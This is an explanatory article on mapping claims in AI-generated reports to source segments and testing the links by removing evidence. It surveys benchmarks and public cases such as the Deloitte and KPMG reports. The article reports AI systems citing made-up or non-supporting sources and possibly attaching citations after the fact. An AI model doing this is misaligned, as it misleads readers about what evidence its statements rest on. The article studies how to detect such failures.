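# Linking Claims in AI-Generated Reports to Evidence, and Testing the Links by Removing Sources

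## Why a citation in an AI-generated report is not yet evidence

An AI-generated report is a document that a language model writes in answer to a question, usually with citations to its sources. Systems built to write such reports are called deep research agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly searches the web and fetches pages to build a pool of evidence, then writes the report from the question and that pool. The underlying technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. The model can then draw on documents that are newer or more specialised than its training data, and readers can follow the citations back to the sources.

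This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the output depends on the passages, though. The model usually generates a citation as more text, just as it generates the sentence before it, and a footnote number looks the same whether or not the cited page supports the sentence. Someone has to check, and the results can go into a map that links each statement in the report to the passages that supposedly support it. A simple way to test the map is to remove a passage and see whether the checker still approves the statement.

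### An invented example

The trial in this example is invented. Suppose a model has written a report on preventing falls in hospital, and the report contains the sentence "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75". That sentence is a *claim*, a single statement that someone can check on its own. The model that wrote it is the *writer model*. Four passages were available to it:

- s1: Falls went from 50 to 41 per 1,000 patient-days. (One patient spending one day in hospital makes one patient-day.)
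- s2: All participants were over 75.
- s3: A press release with the whole claim in it, "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75".
- s4: The trial ran at six hospitals.

Each of these is a *source segment*, an identified piece of a source, such as a sentence, a table cell or a log entry. The arithmetic is correct, since a drop from 50 to 41 is 9, or 18% of 50. The claim needs both s1 and s2, because only s2 gives ages and s2 doesn't report falls. The press release covers the whole claim by itself, although it may only repeat the trial's figures. s4 is true and comes from the same trial, but it has no bearing on the claim.

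An *evidence link* is a stored record that a given segment supports a given claim. A good map of this report would link the claim to s1 and s2, and perhaps to s3. A bad map might link it to s4, and readers would have to open the source to see the error.

The *validator* is the person, model or program that decides whether the given evidence supports a claim. A *support check* runs the validator with the linked segments present. If the validator is a language model, it also has *memorised knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can use without being given a source. If the falls trial were famous, such a validator might approve the claim given only s4. The writer model could also have produced the 18% from memorised knowledge, without reading anything.

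### Four ways a citation can fail

The most basic failure is a source that does not exist. It is also the easiest to catch, since the address leads nowhere or a library search finds nothing. A removal test adds nothing because there is no segment to remove. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even in retrieval-based systems, 3–13% of citations have made-up web addresses. Lookups are easy, but people skip them; the same paper cites a survey of researchers in which 87% claimed always to verify AI-generated citations, while 42% copied bibliography entries without checking them. A dead link may also belong to a real page that has gone offline. The paper cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013–2023 are no longer accessible, so a reader whose lookup fails should search by title before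 concluding that the source was made up.

A source can also exist but not support the claim, as when the falls claim is linked to s4. For this reason, *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, checks existence and support separately. Of 4,649 citations to real sources, a model judge rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second judge rated 10.6% as not supporting it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

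Such errors often involve genuine information. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Human annotators found 53 unsupported numbers, and 47 of them were real values from the agent's own files, taken from a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. After adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, the share is 81%. In the falls report, an error of this kind would be an 18% that belonged to another ward. It would look right, and a search of the files would find it.

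A competent support check should reject a link like the one to s4. The removal test is useful when the support check has wrongly accepted the link. If the validator approves the claim both with s4 and without it, the approval did not depend on s4.

Partial support is harder to catch. If the falls claim is linked only to s1, the 18% has a source but "over 75" does not. Partial support was the largest group in *OpenBioRQ*, and a hurried reader can easily miss it because the source does contain the most striking part of the sentence. A removal test can miss it too. A lenient validator might accept the claim when s1 is present and reject it when s1 is removed, just as it would if the link were sound. The test would not reveal the missing evidence about age unless someone had first noticed that the claim has two parts.

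Finally, a source can support a claim even if the writer model didn't use it. The model may have written the sentence from memory, or copied it from the press release, and then cited s1 and s2 because they fit, which is usually called post-rationalisation. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether falls dropped by 18%, but a good deal to an auditor who wants to know how the report was produced. The removal test cannot detect it, because the test queries the validator, which had no part in writing the report.

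### Three public cases

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Correspondence that DEWR later released shows that, three days before the delivery date, a department official sent the firm a list of broken footnote links to fix. The worst references had no links. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, according to a journalist's enquiry that DEWR forwarded to Deloitte that August. The journalist also raised a real article that the report cited under the wrong title to support a point about modular system design. The article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A further enquiry identified a quotation that a judge never wrote and a case citation that leads to an unrelated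 migration case. The report therefore cited both invented sources and real sources that did not support its text.

In a letter of 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance has released, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. It said they had reviewed the output and caught some of the errors. A table in DEWR's released papers marks each footnote "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes mostly about authors, dates and links. These checks are worth doing, but "Accurate" appears to mean that the source exists as described, which leaves open whether it supports the sentence above the footnote.

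Accounts of the refund differ, apparently because of confusion over currency. Fortune (2025) gives a figure of $290,000, which is the price of the whole report in US dollars. DEWR's letter of 8 September 2025 demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A DEWR spokesperson told CFO Dive, a trade publication, that the refund was over A$97,000 on a contract of about A$440,000, which is roughly 22%. Deloitte stood by its findings but apologised to the department in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The corrected report needed correcting again in February 2026.

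KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents in October 2025 and took it down in 2026. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report described their use of AI incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG said it was investigating. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* audits the report's citations in detail. GPTZero sells a tool for detecting faulty citations, so it has an interest in finding them, but its tables show how it reached its judgments. Of 45 citations, GPTZero judged 5 accurate and 28 garbled versions of real sources, and could not trace the other 12. It then rated whether the 33 traceable sources supported the text. By a count of its table, 12 supported it, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not.

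Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its text. Two gave partial support and two gave none, including the article cited for UBS. Eleven of the twelve sources that fully supported the text had garbled references. Checking the accuracy of the references would therefore have been a poor way to check support, and vice versa. One source cited for a company's use of AI "agents" was about human agents.

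In a simpler case, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft national AI policy in April 2026, while it was open for public comment, because its reference list contained fictitious sources. Malatsi said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. The Next Web counts at least six fabrications among the 67 academic citations, which would take perhaps a day to look up.

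### How often citations fail to support their claims

Public scandals are a poor guide to how often citations fail, because journalists report the bad cases. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 130 research questions to 14 models with web search. Software split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citation, and fetched the cited page. The study then checked whether the link opened, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A language model made the second and third judgments, and the researchers calibrated its factual verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 judgments by hand.

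For the eleven closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links opened at least 94% of the time and pages were on topic at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, nearly all the links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the pages would have formed a very good impression of those reports.

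When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page fetches) from 2 to 150 for two of the models, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, an average fall of 42 percentage points. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts across sources when they have many to combine, which would fit the misplaced numbers in *Beyond fabrication*.

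Two choices in the study push these failure rates up. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was never meant to cover, and the judge marks uncertain cases as unsupported. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in the study. More generally, a failure rate depends on the validator used to measure it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that showing the validator only the opening of a source inflates the apparent failure rate severalfold, because the support may lie further down. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for the check on topic, but they describe no such cut for the check on facts. Validators can also miss unsupported claims. In the 2026 paper, a threshold that caught 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of a harder set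 that humans had labelled as unsupported.

A claim may still be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which some agents summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that condensed a single document made few mistakes, but the agent that wrote the notes in Nvidia's AI-Q system made errors in 71% of sampled sentences. The researchers traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements without full support in its input. In the rest, the statement had a basis in the material, but the citation was missing, incomplete or had dropped out at an earlier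 stage. This split is approximate, because the automatic labels matched human ones exactly in only 76% of 50 test sentences, but it suggests that many unsupported claims could be repaired by finding the right segment and linking it.

All of these studies use a language model for at least part of the validation, and the model's "supported" verdict might come from the page or from its memory.

The removal test takes away the segments linked to a claim that has passed its support check, then reruns the validator on the same claim. If the verdict is still "supported", it did not depend on those segments, and the evidence link remains unproven.

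## Dividing a report into claims and linking them to source segments

A removal test can take away only the source segments that a map links to claims, so its result depends on how the map divides the report and its sources. Building a map takes five steps: split the report's sentences into claims, restore the context each claim lost in the split, divide the sources into segments, find the segments that bear on each claim, and store the links. Language models now do most of this work, and a mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones.

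### Splitting sentences without changing them

Many sentences in a report make more than one statement. The FActScore method (2023) popularised breaking a text into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checking them one by one. Some sentences, such as examples and hypotheticals, contain nothing to check and would otherwise count against a text for lacking evidence, so *DecMetrics* (2025) tests whether each statement is verifiable.

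A bad split can pass every later check. Suppose the software shortens "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75" to the claim "Falls dropped by 18%". Segment s1 is enough to support that claim, so the link should pass both the support check and the removal test. But the map has no evidence for "over 75", which is still in the report.

Splitting a sentence more finely causes a different problem. The software might produce two claims, "Falls dropped by 18%" and "The patients were over 75", and link them to s1 and s2. Both links are correct, but the second claim no longer identifies which patients it describes, so a sentence from any other trial of patients over 75 would also support it. Evidence from two different trials could then support the two claims even if the original sentence was false.

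The usual remedy is decontextualisation, which means rewriting each claim so that it stands alone, replacing pronouns with names and restoring dates, places and conditions. "The patients were over 75" becomes "The patients in the falls trial were over 75", ideally with the trial's registered name. The validator then has to check the added words too. If a program called it "the six-hospital trial", s4 would become part of the evidence for the new claim, although it had no bearing on the original. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating facts and restoring their context. Its system looks for passages on the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim, then rescores them against the full claim. For the falls sentence, the simplest answer is to keep it whole and link it to s1 and s2 together.

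Leaving a claim whole is also risky. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system tended to treat complex statements as single units and then accept them on partial evidence. The claim about falls can safely be left whole only if the validator checks the age as well as the percentage.

Errors in splitting may be fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, manually compared 120 randomly chosen passages with the claims its software had drawn from them and found problems in 11 (9%). Five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three passages needed further splitting, two claims contained a pronoun or similar reference that was unclear without the original passage, and one claim was uninformative. The software had invented nothing and left nothing out. Correcting the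 splits barely changed the scores overall, but a slight shift in meaning can matter a good deal to someone who relies on that one sentence.

Even a clean split doesn't always help the validator. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) used FActScore's method to split 399 complex Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the evidence for it. A language model then judged whether each whole rumour was true. The researchers scored its performance by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, where 1 is perfect.

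Without splitting, the model scored 0.56. Listing the parts, each with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict, raised the score to 0.63. Repeating the same block of evidence after every part instead produced a gain in F1 small enough to be due to chance. On MMM-Fact, a second collection, which has no evidence marked for individual parts, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

The gain on the rumours also depended on the annotators' verdicts. Without them, the model scored 0.55 even with matching evidence, slightly worse than with no splitting. Earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting helps, and Akhter and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to these two conditions, matching evidence and reliable verdicts. For a map, this means that each part of a sentence should have its own link and its own reliable verdict, and copying the sentence's footnote onto every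 part provides neither.

### How large a segment should be

If the map links the falls claim to the whole trial report, the link is correct, but a reviewer has to search the report for the evidence. A removal test would also take away s1, s2 and s4 together, without showing which of them mattered. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues observe in *LAQuer* that linking whole sentences to whole documents can overwhelm a reader who wants to check one fact. Smaller links are more precise but may not match the part the reader cares about. In their approach, the reader selects words in the generated text and the software finds the corresponding words in the source.

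Very small segments lose their meaning without the surrounding text. If the trial printed its results in a table, the cell containing "41" can't be understood without its row and column headings and its unit. A sentence that begins "They were all over 75" needs the sentence before it. A map can store such a segment together with the text that explains it, but in a removal test the explanatory text must also be removed. If the table's caption gives the 18%, removing only the cell leaves the evidence in place.

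Showing the validator less text also makes it less accurate. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert reports written by AI, gave a validator either the full cited documents or only the most relevant chunks of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each. Using chunks cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims, but F1 against human judgments fell from 0.92 to 0.87. A sensible default segment is one sentence of prose or one table cell with its headings, with the full source available for doubtful cases.

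### Finding the segments that bear on a claim

To find candidate source segments, software usually ranks segments by the words they share with the claim or by how similar they are in meaning. To compare meanings, it uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A validator then decides which candidates support the claim.

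Ranking by similarity favors segments worded like the claim, even when they are weak evidence. In the falls example, the press release (s3) would rank first because it repeats the claim word for word, so a program that keeps only the best match would link the claim to the weakest source. The sentence about age (s2) would rank much lower because it doesn't mention falls, yet the trial's own figures cannot support the claim without it.

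In 2026, researchers built a pipeline for biomedical answers that divides each answer into claims and links them to sources after the answer is written. One model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. An embedding model compares every claim with every sentence of the source and drops pairs below a similarity threshold. Another model labels whether the source sentence in each remaining pair supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

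The labels sort the claims into four groups. Faithful claims have supporting evidence, hallucinated claims have contradicting evidence, ambiguous claims have both, and unverified claims have neither. In answers to questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, 67.3% of claims were faithful. For PubMedQA, another collection, 85.6% were unverified, perhaps because PubMedQA removes the conclusion from each abstract it supplies as a source. The pipeline can search more widely for evidence about unverified claims.

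To train and test the pipeline, the researchers assembled 300 questions with answers and sources. GPT-5.1 split the answers into 1,564 claims and proposed links to the sources. Two annotators answered eight yes-or-no questions about each claim and its links, and agreed on 88% of these judgments. A third person reviewed the 168 claims that drew an objection and found more mistakes in the linking than in the splitting, rewriting 48 claims and correcting 108 supporting links and 64 contradicting ones.

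On the 210 questions kept for testing, the pipeline scored an F1 of 0.71 for finding supporting sentences and 0.94 for contradicting ones. Without the splitting step, the scores were 0.61 and 0.49. The contradiction scores probably make the method look better than it is. The original sources contained few contradictions, so the researchers had a model write one contradicting sentence for each claim, and these make up 1,564 of the 1,675 contradictions in the data. Sentences written to oppose a single claim are probably easy to match to that claim and harder to match to a longer sentence containing it.

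The researchers also tested whether such links help readers. In a first trial with only four graduate students, checking an answer took an average of 116 seconds when links connected claims to source sentences, and 446 seconds when they connected the whole answer to passages. Thirty people took part in a study of a later version of the system, which had test data from seven domains. Readers caught 27.9% of contradictions with links to whole documents and 51.9% with links that marked both support and contradiction. With links that marked only support, they caught 23.4%, no better than with whole documents. The researchers suggest that readers who see only support assume the evidence is complete. This is a good reason for a map to store contradicting segments as well.

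Evidence for a claim is harder to find in a long document. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao et al., 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which asks models to find the claims in a full research paper and the evidence for each one elsewhere in the same paper. Doctoral students annotated 100 papers on AI for comparison. Of the six models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 for claims (0.59) and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest for evidence (0.47). GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence the students had marked, but about two-thirds of the passages it picked were not among those they had marked.

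Claude returned 174 claim-evidence pairs when asked to find all the claims first and then all the evidence, but 639 when asked to search for evidence one claim at a time. With the second method, claims and evidence were 119 sentences apart on average. Human annotators linked claims to closer evidence, so some of the extra links were probably noise. These models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better. But people also disagree about the links. When a second group re-annotated 30 of the papers, its F1 against the first group was 0.76 for claims, 0.66 for evidence and 0.62 for the links between them. A map of a long paper will therefore contain some links that competent people would dispute.

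### Citations that a later sentence inherits

Writers don't repeat a footnote after every sentence. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the claims that could be checked against an outside source had no citation of their own, so a program that looks only at footnotes would skip them. Onweller and colleagues used a rule that applies a citation to every uncited sentence before it, which links too many sentences to sources.

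*DEER* uses a more selective method, which its researchers call back-tracking. A language model first sorts the report's claims into six types: those with a citation, those whose source appears in the same section, those whose source appears in an earlier section, recaps of the report's own content, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. For an uncited claim of the second or third type, the model names the earlier sentences on which the claim depends. The claim then inherits their citations:

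V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s itself; r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences s depends on; and V(s) is the full set of sources to check.

In Han and colleagues' example, a cited sentence states that layered solar cells reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to the layering of materials, and the first sentence of the following paragraph predicts that solar farms will need less land. Both inherit the first sentence's citation. Another sentence states that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. This claim doesn't depend on any earlier sentence, so it correctly remains without a source.

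Back-tracking raised the share of checkable claims linked to a source from 62.5% to about 91%. In a test on 131 claims, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct. Taking every citation within a window around the claim found more of the correct citations, up to 93%, but also included many more irrelevant ones. The test covered only claims the software had already categorized correctly, so performance on a new report would probably be lower.

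An inherited citation is also only a candidate until the validator checks whether the source supports the claim. The prediction about land use, for example, inherits a source on laboratory efficiency, which may not discuss solar farms at all. *DEER* counts a claim that fails this check as unsupported. Because the inherited citation points to a whole document, someone building a map of segments must then search that document for the specific sentence that supports the claim.

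### Links made during and after writing

Software can instead record links while the writer model writes. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) has the model alternate between a reference and the statement that rests on it. *TRACER* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, has the model produce a record with each sentence, containing the sentence's identifier, the tool call that supplied the evidence, the evidence itself and the type of relation between the evidence and the sentence. Software then checks that the tool call took place, that the evidence is authentic and that the relation holds. Each check scores 0 or 1 and the program multiplies the scores, so one bad link reduces the traceability score of the whole answer to zero. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) also has the model produce records as it writes, because ordinary citations don't distinguish a direct quotation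 from a conclusion that requires some reasoning.

Citing in a single pass is quicker, as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes, but it relies on the model following the citation format correctly. Adding citations in a second pass takes more computation but works with models that have had no special training. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of methods that use external evidence retrieve it before writing, and 18% retrieve it afterwards.

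*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the advanced method that added citations afterwards included 75% of the expected citations and scored 42% on correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the method that cited while writing. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% on correctness but included only 27% of the expected citations, while adding citations afterwards scored 75% on correctness and included 74%.

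The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The paper's measure of correctness includes recall, which should be low when most of the expected citations are missing, so the 94% may describe only the claims that received a citation. Nearly all the methods also used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap may differ with current models.

These results suggest that searching for links after writing gives the most complete map, but such a search doesn't show where a sentence came from. A link recorded during writing is somewhat better evidence of that, although the model could still have written the sentence from memory and filled in the record to match. It makes sense to keep the links recorded during writing, search afterwards for missing ones, and note how each link was made.

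### What to store, and what a matching quotation proves

A link should contain enough for a stranger to find the evidence and see whether it has changed. For the link between the falls claim and s1, the record might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | c12, with the full text of the claim | Identifies the statement under test |
| Source version | Trial report, version 2, copy saved on 3 March 2026 | Separates this text from earlier and later versions |
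| Exact location | Page 6, characters 1,204 to 1,251 | Takes the reviewer to the right place |
| Quoted text | "Falls went from 50 to 41 per 1,000 patient-days." | Preserves the segment itself |
| Hash | A fingerprint computed from the quoted text | Reveals any change to the segment |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If a later version of the trial report gives 43 falls instead of 41, the new sentence will have a different hash, and the software can flag the link for review. Harmless changes, such as a double space or a different style of quotation mark, also alter the hash, so programs usually standardize the text before computing the hash.

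A hash of one sentence won't reveal a change elsewhere in the document, such as a retraction notice added to the first page, so the record should also include a hash of the whole file. It should include a hash of the claim too, because an editor who changes "over 75" to "over 65" has made a new claim that nobody has checked. Software should reject a record if any of these fields is empty.

A program can use the quotation and the saved copy to check whether the quoted words appear at the stated place. An exact match proves that the words were in that version of the source, so the quotation was not invented, and the check takes very little computation. A failed match is less conclusive, because text taken from a PDF often has broken words and stray hyphens. The program should clean up the text and try again before anyone concludes that the writer model invented the quotation.

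A match doesn't prove that the quotation supports the claim, since a quotation from s4 would match just as well. It also doesn't show that the quotation represents its source fairly. If the full sentence had read "Falls went from 50 to 41 per 1,000 patient-days, but only after two wards closed", the first half would still match word for word. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for such evidence, which seems to support a claim until the reader sees the surrounding text or a missing condition. A validator that reads only the stored quotation can't detect this, so it should also receive the sentences on either side.

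## When a segment supports a claim

A matching quotation may have no bearing on the claim, so a validator needs a definition of support. A segment supports a claim if a careful reader could affirm the claim from the segment alone, using ordinary knowledge of the language but no outside knowledge of the subject. For the falls claim, s1 and s2 together meet this standard, but s1 alone does not. The removal test separately checks whether the validator would still approve the claim without the segment.

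### The "according to" test

The definition goes back to Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Earlier studies of made-up content in generated text had used different definitions and instructions, which made their results hard to compare. AIS offered a single test, under which a sentence s is attributable to a part of a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s".

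In the main example, P is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The passage doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can work it out, so the sentence passes.

A reader can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. AIS therefore tests a decontextualised version of the sentence, which names Harrison and the album. In the human studies, annotators first read the sentence without the source and judged whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the sentence. A sentence failed if it was misleading, left out important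 context or changed even a slight detail.

Two terms in the test are imprecise. Readers differ in what they know, so no real reader quite matches the "generic hearer", and whoever runs the check decides how strict the "chosen level of confidence" is. These two terms probably cause much of the disagreement between validators.

### Three verdicts

A validator that returns only yes or no gives the same "no" to a source that contradicts a claim and a source that doesn't settle it. For example, a source reporting that falls rose from 41 to 50 contradicts the falls claim, while one reporting only that the trial ran at six hospitals leaves it open. Many systems therefore use three verdicts: *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*.

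*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) defines a claim as "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that cannot be true if the claim is true. If the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict on any claim about it is "insufficient". In one of the paper's examples, evidence that a school opened in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but evidence that the school is in Paris and teaches art does not.

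The rule makes sense because a source can leave out a fact for many reasons. The source may be short, older than the fact, or about something else. The rule also greatly affects results. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a second model compared claims from a sample of them with Wikipedia. On average, it rated 68.4% of an article's claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as insufficient. If it had counted the insufficient claims as refuted, GPT-5-mini would have appeared to be wrong nearly a third of the time.

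The judge sometimes broke this rule even though it was in its instructions. Software changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because the judge's own explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". "Refuted" was also the verdict that a human checker disputed most often.

Other studies grade support as full, partial or none. Under the three verdicts, a partially supported claim gets "not enough information". The map should record which part lacks evidence so that a reviewer can look for the missing segment. A refuted claim needs a correction, or a decision about which source to believe.

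### Hard cases

The 18% figure appears in neither s1 nor s2, but the segments support it because calculating it takes only arithmetic. Other calculations also depend on unstated assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical editions. The falls claim has an unstated assumption too. Because s1 gives a rate, the number of falls dropped by less than 18% if the hospitals had more patient-days in the later period. Most readers would take "falls dropped" to mean the rate, but a careful writer would write "the rate of falls dropped".

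A program that only checks whether the claim's numbers appear in the source would reject the 18%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a validator with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the paper's test, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each kind.

Dropped qualifiers are harder to judge. Suppose a source reports that falls decreased by 18% on wards with extra night staff, and the claim is that falls decreased by 18% across the hospital. The claim covers wards that the source doesn't, so the verdict is "not enough information". But writers often drop harmless qualifiers, and validators disagree about which ones are harmless. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied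 their criterion for overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did. A reasonable policy is to require a qualifier if a reader might act differently after seeing it.

s1 alone doesn't support the claim that new bed alarms reduced falls by 18%, because it doesn't mention alarms. Adding a segment that says when the hospitals installed the alarms wouldn't help much, since the drop could have had another cause. A segment in which the researchers conclude that the alarms caused the drop would support the claim, even if their study was too weak to justify that conclusion, because judging the study is a separate task. Writing "the researchers concluded that the alarms reduced falls" is safer, because that sentence is true even if they were wrong.

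Some claims summarise many passages. To affirm "Most of the twelve trials found fewer falls", a reader needs the results of at least seven trials. AIS allows for this because P can be a set of parts, although joint support complicates the removal test. Long summaries are also harder to validate, because a validator can miss one wrong detail among many correct ones. One collection in Hobbs and Hinson's test pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences. One of the models in their system caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries on its own. The full system caught 33, largely because it checked one sentence at a time.

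For a claim of absence, such as "None of the trial reports mentions a broken hip", the evidence is the lack of any mention. Someone would have to read every report in full, not just some of the segments, to affirm it. The map should therefore link the claim to the whole set of documents and record what the search covered. Reports that don't mention hips don't support "No patient broke a hip", because that is a claim about the patients rather than the reports.

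Finally, the citing sentence can add information that needs its own evidence, as with "the six-hospital trial". CheckThat! 2026 was a competition in which software wrote fact-checking articles, and a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. In the University of Technology Sydney's entry, described in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), opening each citing sentence with the website's name ("According to" followed by the address) raised the share of sentences that passed by about 3.5 percentage points. Adding a clause that named the fact-checker who had reviewed the claim lowered the share by 3.7 points. The cited page had no information about who later reviewed the claim, so the lower pass rate was justified, even though the evidence for the rest of the sentence hadn't changed.

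### How automatic validators work

Many earlier validators were entailment classifiers. Such a model is trained on many labelled pairs of evidence and claim, and estimates the probability that the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the three verdicts, and a program usually accepts the claim if the probability of entailment passes a threshold, often 0.5. MiniCheck, a small model from 2024, was trained on synthetic examples and matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents.

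Classifiers are fast and take little compute, but they can learn shortcuts. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a small validator. One training method produced a version that tended to output "yes" whenever the claim reused the document's wording. A validator like that would approve a link to s4 if the claim repeated s4's wording, even if s4 didn't support it.

A language-model judge is a general model given written instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a statement and one cited passage, and asked it to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". The instructions suggested checking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" before the statement, which is almost the same as the AIS test. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability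 instead of generating text. These models are now among the most accurate validators.

Some systems split a claim and check each part separately. The system in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* accepts a sentence only if every part passes. This rule follows from the definition of support, but it compounds errors. If a validator correctly accepts 90% of supported parts, and its errors are independent, it will accept only about 73% of supported claims with three parts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

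### How often validators agree with people

The largest public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from eleven collections, each with a document and a human label. Its measure is balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In the largest collection, 92% of the claims are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have 92% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

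The best validators score just under 80%. GauntletScore, which combines three models from different providers, scored 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, but they have published its verdicts so that others can check the score. Progress has been slow, given that *ThinknCheck* lists GPT-4 at 75.3%. Scores vary greatly with the material. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, but 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of experts' questions where every leading system scores about as low. In an earlier comparison, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), all eleven general models scored higher on REVEAL than on the news summaries.

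A single score also doesn't show which errors a validator makes. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the collections. One of its component models alone accepted 89.1% of supported claims but rejected only 66.6% of unsupported ones. Suppose a report has 100 linked claims, of which 20 are unsupported. At these rates, GauntletScore would accept about 5 of the 20 and the single model about 7. But GauntletScore would also reject about 14 of the 80 supported claims, so nearly half of the claims it sent back to a reviewer would be supported.

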